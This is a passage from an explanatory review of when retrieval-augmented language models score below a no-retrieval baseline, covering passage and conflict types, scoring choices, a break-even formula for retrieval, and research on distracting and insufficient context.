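# Why retrieval-augmented language models can do worse than no retrieval when the evidence is noisy or contradictory

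## What does it mean for retrieval to make a language model worse?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model in which a search system finds passages of text and adds them to the prompt, the text given to the model. Without those passages, the model must answer from what it learned in training, which papers call parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters. Retrieval often improves the answers. But a search can return text that lacks the answer or points to a wrong one, and the model can then score lower than it would have with no passages. Researchers disagree widely about how often this happens, partly because they do not all make the same comparison.

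### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They argued for the method because a model that works from memory cannot easily expand or revise what it has memorised, gives little insight into where a prediction came from, and may "hallucinate", or produce fluent statements with no basis in fact. A searchable collection of documents helps with all three problems, since an editor can replace an outdated page without retraining the model and a reader can inspect the passage behind an answer. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, add the commercial motive. No model has learned a client's files or yesterday's news in training, and adding them through further training requires access to the model's parameters, which the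 owners of closed models do not give.

Suppose someone asks when the lighthouse at Harrow Point, an invented place, first had an electric lamp. Before the question arrives, the operator has cut the document collection into passages and built an index, a data structure that makes them searchable. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each.

The search system scores each passage against the question and ranks the passages by score. One family of methods counts shared words. Its standard formula, BM25, gives higher scores to passages that contain the exact terms of the question, especially rare terms. BM25 takes little compute and is hard to outperform, but it misses paraphrases. For example, a passage about "the electrification of the lantern" may rank low for a question about an electric lamp. The other family uses embeddings. A neural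 network turns the question and each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is usually the dot product of the two vectors, computed by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

The system keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 in training, while *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested values from 5 to 100. Software joins these passages to the question, usually with an instruction in front, and the model writes its answer. Lewis and colleagues trained the language model and part of the search system together. Most later systems leave the model unchanged and only add the retrieved text to its input. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes this set-up as running an off-the-shelf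 search over Wikipedia and joining the result to the question. In the newest, "agentic" systems, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for, and how many times.

The basic procedure scores passages by their resemblance to the question, without checking whether they are true or contain the answer. It returns the top *k* passages even when nothing in the collection mentions Harrow Point. Poor passages are therefore a normal result of the method, and what matters is how the model handles them.

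### Kinds of passage

Say that the correct answer is 1931. The search might bring back any of the following.

| Kind of passage | Invented example | Relation to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence | "Engineers replaced the oil burner at Harrow Point lighthouse with an electric lamp in April 1931." | Human annotators marked it as settling the question |
| Unrelated passage | "A sourdough starter needs fresh flour every day at room temperature." | Another subject |
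| Distractor | "Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1874 and stands 31 metres high. Its last keeper left in 1988." | The right subject, without the answer |
| Misleading passage | "My grandfather kept the light at Harrow Point and was still trimming oil wicks there in 1940." | Points to a wrong answer |

A distractor is a passage that is related to the question but doesn't contain the answer. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice et al., 2024) illustrates this with a question about the colour of Napoléon's horse and a passage that gives the colour of his wife's horse. The researchers collected distractors by taking the highest-scoring passages that lacked the answer, but they had to draw unrelated passages at random from the collection. A working retriever will often give the model distractors and seldom give it unrelated passages.

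A passage can mislead without saying anything false. The grandfather in the example may well have trimmed wicks in 1940, if the keepers kept the oil lamp as a backup and the writer didn't mention it. A web page that dates the change to 1947, on the other hand, misleads because the date is wrong.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear in practice. A second passage that also gives 1931 is just as useful as the gold one, but no annotator marked it, so it is not gold; Cuconasu and colleagues call it "relevant". They decide whether a passage contains the answer by searching for the answer's exact words, and they acknowledge that the words can appear by chance. "A storm broke the lantern glass in 1931" would count as containing the answer. Other researchers ask whether the passages hold enough information for a plausible answer, a property they call sufficient context. Terms also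 differ between papers. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) keeps "distracting" and "random". *Worse than Zero-shot* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, a fact-checking benchmark that sorts documents by their effect on a model's verdict. It uses "unrelated" for distractors, meaning text on the right topic that does not settle the claim. It reserves "misleading" for slanted or partial accounts and calls deliberately planted errors "fabricated". Two papers that both measure the effect of "unrelated" text may therefore be measuring different things.

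### Kinds of conflict

A passage can conflict with what the model learned in training or with another passage. If the model learned that Harrow Point got its electric lamp in 1931, and the prompt contains the page that gives 1947, there is a context-memory conflict. If the prompt contains both the gold passage and the 1947 page, the passages conflict with each other, whatever the model learned. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024), a survey, makes this distinction and attributes conflicts between passages mainly to misinformation and outdated text.

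Neither term implies which side is right. If a model learned 1947 from a careless website during training, the gold passage creates the context-memory conflict. Following the passage would then correct the model, but it would mislead the model if the passage were wrong and the model's memory right, and the two cases can look the same in the prompt. Sources can also disagree without either being mistaken. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) lists six types of conflict within the supplied text, only one of which is misinformation. A 1929 guidebook that describes an oil lamp differs from the gold passage in time, "the early thirties" differs from "1931" in granularity, and two lighthouses with the same name would make the question ambiguous.

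The survey adds a third conflict, inside the model's own knowledge, where the answer changes with the wording of the question. A model's score without passages is therefore not fixed either, because it depends on how the experimenter words the questions.

### The no-retrieval baseline

Researchers test whether retrieval makes a model worse by asking it the same questions with and without retrieved passages. The score without passages is the no-retrieval baseline, which papers also call closed-book, zero-shot or zero-context. Let *f*(*q*, *k*) be the model's score on question *q* with *k* passages, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that *f*(*q*, 0) is the baseline for that question. The effect of retrieval is the average of *f*(*q*, *k*) − *f*(*q*, 0) over all the questions, and retrieval hurts when that average is negative.

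When a model answers the same question with and without retrieval, there are four possible outcomes: both answers are right, both are wrong, retrieval corrects a wrong answer, or retrieval makes a right answer wrong. Only the last two change accuracy, so the net effect is the share of answers corrected minus the share made wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without retrieval. If retrieval corrects 15 answers and makes 20 wrong, accuracy falls to 55%. If it corrects 30 and makes 20 wrong, accuracy rises to 70%, but 20 people who would have had a correct answer still get a wrong one.

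Cao and colleagues measure this breakage separately with a no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which *f*(*q*, *k*) is at least as large as *f*(*q*, 0). In both of these imagined systems it would be 80%. They point out that the rate alone can make a bad model look good, since a model that is always wrong never gets worse. A claim that retrieval "hurts" may mean that it lowers the average score or that it makes some answers worse. The first is the stronger claim, because the second is true of almost any real system.

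A looser comparison is easy to confuse with this one. An experimenter can give the model the gold passage alone, then add distractors and watch the score drop. The drop shows that noise hurts performance relative to clean evidence, but not whether the model still does better than it would with no passages. It often does, because the gold passage is still there.

### When the comparison is unfair

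**The prompt may forbid the model to use its own knowledge.** The instruction in *The Power of Noise* requires the model to extract the answer from one of the documents and to reply "NO-RES" if none of them contains it. A model that follows this instruction and is given only the distractor about Harrow Point will reply "NO-RES", even if it could have supplied 1931 from memory. Its score then drops below the baseline because it followed the instruction. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) observe that most earlier work on context-memory conflict used tasks of this sort, in which the model is supposed to follow the passage. They separate tasks that call for the passage alone, the model's own knowledge alone, or both. If the passage gives the date as 1947, that answer is correct in the first kind of task and wrong in the second.

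The test is cleaner when the prompt lets the model use both the documents and its own knowledge. Cao and colleagues use nearly the same prompt with and without documents. The version with documents adds only that the user will supply documents that "might be useful". Zeng and colleagues warn the model that the context is not always relevant or correct.

Some customers do want answers restricted to their own documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells RAG systems, describes the implicit contract of such products as "answer from my documents or say you cannot". Comparing a RAG system with the same model without retrieval makes sense for a user who wants a correct answer from any source, but not for a law firm searching its own files, which would count an answer from the model's memory as a fault even if it were correct.

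**The scoring may count abstentions as errors.** A model abstains when it declines to answer or states that the evidence is insufficient. Plain accuracy scores an abstention as zero, the same as a false answer. For example, the grading prompt in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) marks a missing response as incorrect. If retrieved passages make a model more cautious, its accuracy can fall even as it gives fewer false answers.

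Do Rosario and colleagues, building on an analysis by Kalai and colleagues, replace accuracy with the share of questions answered correctly minus *k* times the share answered wrongly, so abstentions score zero. Here *k* is the penalty for a wrong answer, not the number of retrieved passages. A model that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should answer only when *p* is at least *k*/(*k* + 1). With their penalty of 4, the threshold is 80%. Plain accuracy is the case *k* = 0, where a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

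The choice of scoring rule can reverse the conclusion about whether retrieval hurt. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right without passages and 50 wrong. With passages it gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 40. Accuracy falls from 50% to 45%, so by that measure retrieval hurt. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, the score rises from −1.5 to −0.15, so retrieval helped a great deal. Accuracy can also make retrieval look better than it is if the model abstains more often without passages. It is safest to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for both conditions. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions about the video game *Minecraft*, does something close to this. It gives abstentions zero in its accuracy figure, but it also reports how often a model abstains on the unanswerable questions and how often it attempts the answerable ones. These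 rates still depend on what counts as an abstention, since the strict rule counts only explicit refusals and a lenient one also counts replies that reject the question's premise.

**The questions may have appeared in training.** Popular benchmarks take their questions from public sources and their answers from Wikipedia, which is also a common source of training text. If a model has already seen the questions with their answers, its score without retrieval partly measures its memory of the test. Tang and colleagues discuss this overlap in their review. It tilts the comparison against retrieval, because a high baseline leaves little room for improvement. If the model scores 95% without retrieval, adding passages can raise the score by at most 5 points but can lower it by as many as 95.

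Memorised answers can also make retrieval look better than it is. Do Rosario and colleagues note that a RAG system can use the model's own knowledge to answer a question its documents do not cover, and be scored as though the search had worked. Writing new questions about events after the model's training removes this overlap but introduces the opposite bias, because the model has almost no knowledge of those events and almost any passage will help. Testing the model with no passages, with retrieved passages and with gold evidence lets a researcher tell whether the search failed to find the answer or the model failed to use it.

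### Claim verification

The same comparison applies to fact-checking, where the model receives a statement instead of a question. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) describes such systems as support for human fact-checkers and divides the work into detecting claims, retrieving evidence, verifying the claim and explaining the verdict. FEVER, a widely used benchmark built on Wikipedia, has three labels for the verification step: the evidence supports the claim, the evidence refutes it, or there is not enough information. A two-label version drops the third, and RAGuard likewise asks only for true or false. AVeriTeC, which uses real-world claims, also has a label for conflicting evidence. "Not enough information" describes the evidence, so the label has no clear meaning for a model with no passages, and that model's three-way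 score is hard to compare with a score obtained with evidence. With only true and false, the two scores are comparable. Blind guessing then gets about half the answers right on a balanced set, so if a model with passages scores well below half, the passages are misleading it.

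## How often must the passages be good for retrieval to pay?

The net effect of retrieval on accuracy is the share of answers it corrects minus the share it makes wrong. *When Not to Trust Language Models* gives an early count of both. It uses PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions made by filling templates such as "Who was the director of ...?" with facts from Wikidata, a public database. GPT-3 davinci-003, a large model from 2022, answered each question once alone and once with the top passage from a Wikipedia search. It was right both times on 24% of the questions and wrong both times on 49%. Retrieval corrected its answers on 17% and made them wrong on 10%, so accuracy rose from 34% to 41%.

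The same calculation can give a negative result. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, sorts the questions by whether the model can answer them without retrieval. Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, could answer 18.5% of them. Passages from an embedding search corrected 8.0% of the answers it got wrong alone and broke 51.2% of those it got right. The gain is 0.815 × 8.0 = 6.5 points, the loss is 0.185 × 51.2 = 9.5 points, and the net effect is −3.0 points. At the same two rates, retrieval would hurt a model more if it could answer more questions alone, because it would have fewer answers to correct and more to break.

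Pandey's set-up explains part of the high breakage rate. The collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the top five passages contained the answer for just 16.3% of the questions. The scoring also required an exact match, so a correct but wordy answer counted as wrong. The prompt does not seem to be the cause. When Pandey told a 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped, it scored 12.5%, against 12.0% under the stricter instruction and 19.5% with no passages. With larger models and fuller collections, breakage is much rarer. Cao and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each scored at least as well with ordinary retrieved documents as without them in more than 75% of comparisons. The models were least robust on long answers to customer-support questions, where the score measures word overlap and even a trivial drop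 counts as a degradation.

### The break-even share

Whether retrieval pays depends on how often the search succeeds. Call a passage good if it contains the answer and bad if it does not, and let *g* be the share of questions with good passages. Let *c* be the model's accuracy without retrieval, *r* its accuracy with good passages and *w* its accuracy with bad ones. Accuracy with retrieval is then

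*g* × *r* + (1 − *g*) × *w*

and retrieval pays when this is greater than *c*. Subtracting *w* from both sides gives *g* × (*r* − *w*) > *c* − *w*. As long as good passages beat bad ones, so that *r* − *w* is positive, the condition becomes

*g* > (*c* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

The right-hand side is the break-even share. The numerator, *c* − *w*, is the loss from a bad passage, and the denominator, *r* − *w*, is that loss plus the gain from a good passage, *r* − *c*. If bad passages do no harm, the break-even share is zero and retrieval helps whenever any passage is good. If good passages add nothing, the share is 100% and retrieval can never help.

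In an invented example, a weaker model scores 70% alone, 90% with good passages and 35% with bad ones, so its break-even share of good passages is 35/55, or 64%. A stronger model scores 85%, 92% and 45%, so its break-even share is 40/47, or 85%. If both use a search that finds good passages for 75% of questions, the weaker model rises from 70% to about 76%, and the stronger one falls from 85% to about 80%. The stronger model scores higher in all three conditions, but the search hurts it because a good passage adds only 7 points and a bad one removes 40.

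It is still the better of the two systems, at 80% against 76%. An operator who compares models only with retrieval on would pick it and never notice that it does better without retrieval.

Retrieval would improve the stronger model's accuracy if the search returned good passages for more than 85% of questions, or if the model resisted bad passages better. If *w* rose from 45% to 65%, the break-even share would fall to 74%, just under what the search already delivers. Either way, accuracy with retrieval remains a linear function of *g*. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove that this also holds for any fixed rule that chooses between a passage and the model's memory.

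### Measured break-even shares

Few papers report *c*, *r* and *w* together, but the PopQA results are enough to calculate the break-even share. The top passage contained the answer for 42% of the questions. Davinci-003 answered about 84% of those correctly and about 10% of the rest, compared with 34% of all questions when it had no passage. Its break-even share was therefore 32%, and retrieval helped because the actual share was ten points higher.

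Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured the three quantities directly for a 1.9-billion-parameter model from nanochat, a family of small models whose entire training text is public. The answers to the test questions all appear in that text. The good passage was a 200-word extract around the answer, and the bad passage was an extract from the highest-ranked document that did not contain the answer.

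| Model and questions | No passages (*c*) | Good passages (*r*) | Bad passages (*w*) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker invented model | 70 | 90 | 35 | 64% |
| Stronger invented model | 85 | 92 | 45 | 85% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003, PopQA | 34 | 84 | 10 | 32% |
| nanochat 1.9B, Natural Questions | 22.6 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 11% |
| nanochat 1.9B, SQuAD | 16.9 | 55.1 | 15.4 | 4% |

Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. Nanochat answers so few questions correctly without retrieval that nearly any search helps. Even with four distractors between the answer and the question, it scored 37.8% on Natural Questions, compared with 22.6% with no passages.

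The invented models know far more, and their high break-even shares have real counterparts. In *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024) started with all the gold documents for each question and replaced them with distractors in steps of 20 percentage points, looking for the lowest share of gold documents at which retrieval still beat the model alone. On TriviaQA, trivia questions mostly about well-known people and events, Llama 2 13B needed 80% of the gold documents, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini needed all of them. On Natural Questions the three models needed 40%, 60% and 60%, respectively. On HotpotQA, where a question draws on several documents, they needed 20%, 40% and 40%, though there the percentage counts documents and only roughly approximates a share of questions. Because the steps are wide, a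 reported 60% means the break-even point lies between 40% and 60%.

The thresholds are high partly because *r* stays below 100%. Even with every gold document in the prompt, between 2.4% and 6.9% of all question-answering items went from right to wrong, depending on the model and the dataset. One question was when the Indian Institute of Science got its present name. The document mentioned both 1909, the right answer, and 1958, when the institute gained university status. The model answered 1909 without the document and 1958 with it. On programming tasks, where the documents were reference pages for software libraries, the share reached 12.6%, and for Llama on one of those tasks no level of retrieval was good enough.

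Zhao and colleagues also ran a more realistic version for GPT-4o-mini, with five extra distractors and the gold documents in random positions. Accuracy typically fell by 2 to 6 points at every level. They conclude from the curves' unchanged shape that their thresholds carry over. But by the formula, if *r* and *w* both fall by 4 points while *c* stays the same, the break-even share rises from 64% to 71% for the weaker invented model and from 85% to 94% for the stronger one. Thresholds from clean experiments are therefore probably too low for ordinary use.

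### Popular facts and stronger models

A model's accuracy without retrieval varies widely, and much of the variation depends on how popular the question's subject is. PopQA measures popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. On the 4,000 least popular questions, davinci-003 got 19% right and GPT-NeoX, a much smaller model with 20 billion parameters, got 16%. Greater size had mostly improved knowledge of popular subjects. On obscure subjects, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters and a retrieved passage beat davinci-003 without one. On popular subjects, davinci-003 did as well or better alone. When the system used popularity cut-offs to decide which questions to search for, davinci-003 with BM25 did best searching for only 40% of them, while the smaller models searched for almost all.

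Page views approximate how often a fact appears in training text, which Gu and colleagues could count directly. Without passages, their larger models were more than twice as accurate on facts that appeared in more than fifty training documents as on facts that appeared in one to five. A passage containing the answer narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

It would follow that retrieval helps stronger models less, but the results Gu and colleagues report on Natural Questions offer little support for this. A supporting passage multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for models with 561 million parameters, by 2.1 at 1.9 billion and by 1.9 at 2.2 billion. But break-even depends on the gain in percentage points, which was about 1 for the smallest models (from about 1% to about 2%), 26 at 1.9 billion and 25 at 2.2 billion. The gains at the two larger sizes hardly differ.

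*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared models of very different strength on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, which the researchers wrote themselves. In this kind of fusion, lasers or other drivers compress a fuel capsule until it ignites. Three language models graded the answers against a rubric. Google's Gemma 4 rose from 34.7 to 48.5 with one literature-search system and to 49.4 with another. GPT-5.4 went from 63.2 to 63.9 and 64.5, changes within the margin of error, so retrieval did not hurt it but did add cost. The researchers interpret the results as showing that retrieval helps when it fills a gap in knowledge. That fits, but many of GPT-5.4's remaining errors may have had another cause. Numerical calculations were the hardest type of question for every model, and retrieving a paper on fusion does not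 supply the arithmetic. For GPT-5.4, *r* may have been barely above *c* because no passage could fix the remaining errors.

The same pattern appears in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026), where retrieval greatly improved risk classification for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, but only marginally for larger models, which occasionally dropped a correct judgement after retrieval. In *M4-RAG*, Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about pictures from many cultures. When the retrieved text had little relevance, models kept only 40–60% of the answers they had got right without retrieval. When it was highly relevant, they kept 95–100% and corrected 80–90% of their errors. The largest models kept more of their right answers but corrected fewer of their wrong ones, so retrieval both harmed and helped them less. At the largest sizes, models scored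 as well or better without retrieval.

Among small models, however, some evidence suggests that retrieval helps the larger ones more. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on controlled amounts of text. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for the smaller models, but it raised accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks more for the larger ones. Pandey similarly found that, given a passage certain to contain the answer, a 360-million-parameter model got none of its unknown questions right, while a 7-billion-parameter model got 14.6% right. Plausibly, the benefit first rises with size, as models become able to use a passage, and later falls, as they come to know the answer already, but no single experiment covers the whole range of sizes.

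Even among large models, size doesn't reliably predict how much retrieval helps. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) used 100 biomedical questions for which every search method had returned text judged to contain the answer. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 41% to 66% with BM25 passages, while the score of Qwen2.5 72B, which is almost the same size, hardly changed.

### Where the formula falls short

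The share *g* has to describe what reaches the model, which can differ from what the search found. Many systems trim retrieved documents to fit a length budget. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) found that trimming removed the answer in 27% of 7,739 cases where the search had ranked every gold document in the top five. Across its HotpotQA runs, the average F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, was 0.596 when the answer reached the prompt and 0.123 when it did not. An operator who puts the search's success rate into the formula will overestimate *g*.

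A single *w* also treats all bad passages alike, though some are merely empty and others point to a wrong answer. The harm they do can differ greatly. A distractor took 3.2 points off nanochat's score on Natural Questions, whereas the misleading documents in RAGuard pushed every model that Zeng and colleagues tested below 50% on a true-or-false task. The weaker invented model could have a search that finds good passages for 60% of questions, which is below its break-even share of 64%. If the passages for the other 40% are all misleading, and the model scores 35% on those questions, overall accuracy is 68% and retrieval hurts. If the passages are instead empty for 30% of questions, where the model scores 65%, and misleading for only 10%, accuracy is 77% and retrieval helps. A system whose collection is incomplete but accurate can therefore tolerate a much worse search than one that draws on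 unreliable pages.

Finally, the search tends to succeed more often on questions the model can already answer. Popular subjects have more text about them, so they are easier both to learn and to find. In the PopQA figures, davinci-003 alone correctly answered about 51% of the questions for which the search found the answer and about 22% of those for which it didn't. Many good passages therefore went to questions that the model would have got right without them, and many bad ones went to questions that it would have got wrong anyway.

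Based on the same figures, if the search had succeeded equally often on known and unknown questions, with everything else unchanged, retrieval would have corrected about 22% of the answers instead of 17% and broken about 14% instead of 10%. The overlap therefore made retrieval change fewer answers, but the net gain is 7 or 8 points either way.

Values of *r* and *w* measured with one search system may not hold for another. With the answer in the passage, davinci-003 was right on about 93% of the questions it already knew and about 74% of those it did not. A better search would mostly add passages for questions the model did not know, since those for the easy questions are already found, so *r* would gradually fall as *g* rose. An operator who changes the search has to measure all three accuracies again.

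## Why do passages that lack the answer lower accuracy?

Whether retrieval helps depends partly on *c* − *w*, the accuracy that a model loses when its passages lack the answer. Some of that loss is hard to understand. If a model knows that Harrow Point lighthouse got its electric lamp in 1931, it should still be able to give that date after reading a page on the lighthouse's height, since the page gives no reason to doubt it. Instead, the model may take a wrong answer from the page, such as 1874, the year the lighthouse opened, or it may abstain and reply that the documents do not give the date. These two failures have different causes, and most users would prefer the abstention.

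### From arithmetic problems to retrieved passages

Early evidence came from school maths problems. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to such problems and found that accuracy fell dramatically. A problem of this kind might give the price of a ticket and the number of tickets, ask for the total, and mention that the buyer's brother is twelve. Accuracy improved when models were told to ignore irrelevant information, and when the researchers sampled several solutions and kept the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from graphs of linked quantities to control exactly which distracting facts each one contained. The distractors affected both the steps that models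 chose and the accuracy of their arithmetic.

Maths problems can't be tested without their text, so they don't provide a no-retrieval baseline. Cuconasu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with retrieved passages. They gave four small models the gold passage for each of 10,000 items from Natural Questions and added either distractors or passages from random Wikipedia articles. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 7B, which scored 11.2% with no passages.

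| Passages added to the gold one | Gold next to the question | Gold in the middle | Gold furthest from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 14 distractors | 41.2 | 22.8 | 25.8 |
| 14 random passages | 58.6 | 33.7 | 35.3 |

A single distractor lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%, even with the gold passage next to the question. Distractors from a second search system, trained to distinguish passages that contain the answer from similar ones that don't, lowered accuracy slightly more.

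More surprisingly, random passages sometimes raised accuracy. When the gold passage was next to the question, accuracy was slightly higher with fourteen random passages before it than with the gold passage alone. With four random passages, the accuracy of MPT, another 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 21.5% to 29.3%. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words to ordinary search results also helped Llama 2. The researchers tentatively suggested that a model's attention (the mechanism by which it weighs each earlier word when producing the next) can concentrate on too few words, and that random text prevents this.

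*The Powerless Noise* reproduced both results in the original set-up, then found that random passages had mostly been compensating for a bad prompt. Besides the "NO-RES" instruction described earlier, the original set-up asked for at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and cut every reply off at fifteen. Llama 3 scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with twelve random passages added. The first score was so low because nearly three quarters of the replies were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores. Once the researchers used the models' proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens and dropped the "NO-RES" instruction, Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with fourteen random ones added. Random passages lowered the scores of all five models in that test, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a third prompt, which let models reply that they were unsure, random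 passages helped only Qwen2.5, by about 2 points.

Distractors also lowered accuracy in the reproduction, but they were tested only with the original prompt. The improved prompts were tried only on random passages. Nearly every score in these experiments is far above the no-retrieval baseline, so they don't generally show retrieval doing worse than no retrieval. One of the few exceptions in the original data is MPT, which scored 12.1% with no passages and 10.0% with the gold passage in the middle of eight distractors.

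### What makes a passage distracting

Similarity to the question is the obvious candidate, since a distractor is by definition similar and a random passage is not. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned the idea into a number. They show a model one passage *p* that does not help with question *q* and instruct it to answer from the passage or reply "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect is

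1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | *q*, *p*)

or the probability that the model answers when it should have abstained. A model that answers correctly from memory also scores high, so the researchers use the number only to rank passages for the same question.

The higher a search system ranked an unhelpful passage, the more it distracted the model. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, made the top unhelpful passages even more distracting. A passage that ranks highly after both steps without containing the answer looks much like one that does. These passages lower accuracy even when the prompt also includes the passage with the answer. On Natural Questions, one weakly distracting passage lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by half a point, and one strongly distracting passage lowered it by 6.7 points, from 80.6% to 73.9%. Across seven models, strongly distracting passages lowered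 accuracy by about 6 to 11 points, including 5.9 points for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. Largely the same passages distracted all the models, so switching models would not avoid the problem.

Similarity of subject explains only part of this effect. Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write several types of distracting passages, and those that merely discussed a closely related topic were the least distracting. Passages that mentioned a wrong answer but described it as false or uncertain were much more distracting. In one example, Falcon 3 3B was asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". It was given a passage with the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, and a second passage saying that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

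Related passages can even help when they offer no rival answer. In an example from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football". Adding "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" before the prompt shifted its top answers to "Spanish". The evidence fits a narrower explanation than similarity, namely that a passage distracts mainly when it contains something that could pass for the answer, such as a date when the question asks for one. The opening year of the Harrow Point lighthouse would therefore distract a model much more than its height would.

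### Answering without enough information

A wrong answer may come from a failure of the model or of the search system, and telling which requires knowing whether the passages were adequate. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a question *Q* with passages *C* as having sufficient context if and only if there is an answer *A′* that is plausible given the information in *C*. The definition does not require *A′* to be correct, so a page that wrongly dates the Harrow Point lamp to 1947 is sufficient on its own. Passages that leave two readings open are insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille settles it.

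The definition needs no answer key, so a model can apply it to live questions. Joren and colleagues chose 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages, labelled them by hand, and compared several automatic raters with the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, was right 93% of the time. Checking whether the text contained the known correct answer was right 81% of the time. The sample is small, and the 93% corresponds to eight errors.

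The hand-labelled set gives the cleanest picture of what models do in each case. The figures are percentages of questions.

| Model | Passages | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 |
| | Insufficient | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| | Insufficient | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
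| | Insufficient | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Sufficient | 71.4 | 25.4 | 3.2 |
| | Insufficient | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

When the passages lacked enough information to answer the question, the four models abstained about half the time or more, and three of them gave a wrong answer to more than a third of the questions. Better retrieval would not remove every error, since Gemini and GPT-4o were wrong on one question in seven or eight even when the passages had enough information.

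On three public benchmarks, where the automatic rater supplied the labels, the results with insufficient passages were much better, with leading models right 35–62% of the time. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, as on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the passage supplied one step of the reasoning and the model knew the next, or the passage cleared up an ambiguity in the question. The rater also made mistakes. Joren and colleagues think that most of the right answers came from what the models had learned in training, though many remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without passages. The value of *w* therefore depends heavily on the questions, and a system that abstained whenever its passages were insufficient would discard many correct answers.

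The same paper reports that models abstained less often when given passages. Without them, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 84.1% and GPT-4o on 34.4%. With them, the rates were 18.6%, 52% and 31.2%. The sizes of these drops may be unreliable, because the paper's accuracy figures imply that Claude answered 51–64% of questions correctly with passages, depending on the benchmark, so it could not have abstained on 52% of the questions in any of them.

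A full breakdown for the smaller Mistral 7B is more consistent. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, retrieval raised the share of right answers from 6.6% to 28.8% and cut abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%, while wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, right answers rose from 32% to 46.6% and abstentions barely changed. Retrieval raised accuracy on both benchmarks, although more than half the questions in each had passages that were insufficient to answer them.

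### Passages that give part of the answer

Sufficiency is a yes-or-no property, so it puts pages that nearly give the answer in the same group as pages that don't mention it. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) separates the two. For example, if the question is which disease lovastatin treats and the expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, a "named" page gives that disease. A "family-only" page gives only the broader family, hyperlipidemia, and a "silent" page discusses the drug without mentioning either.

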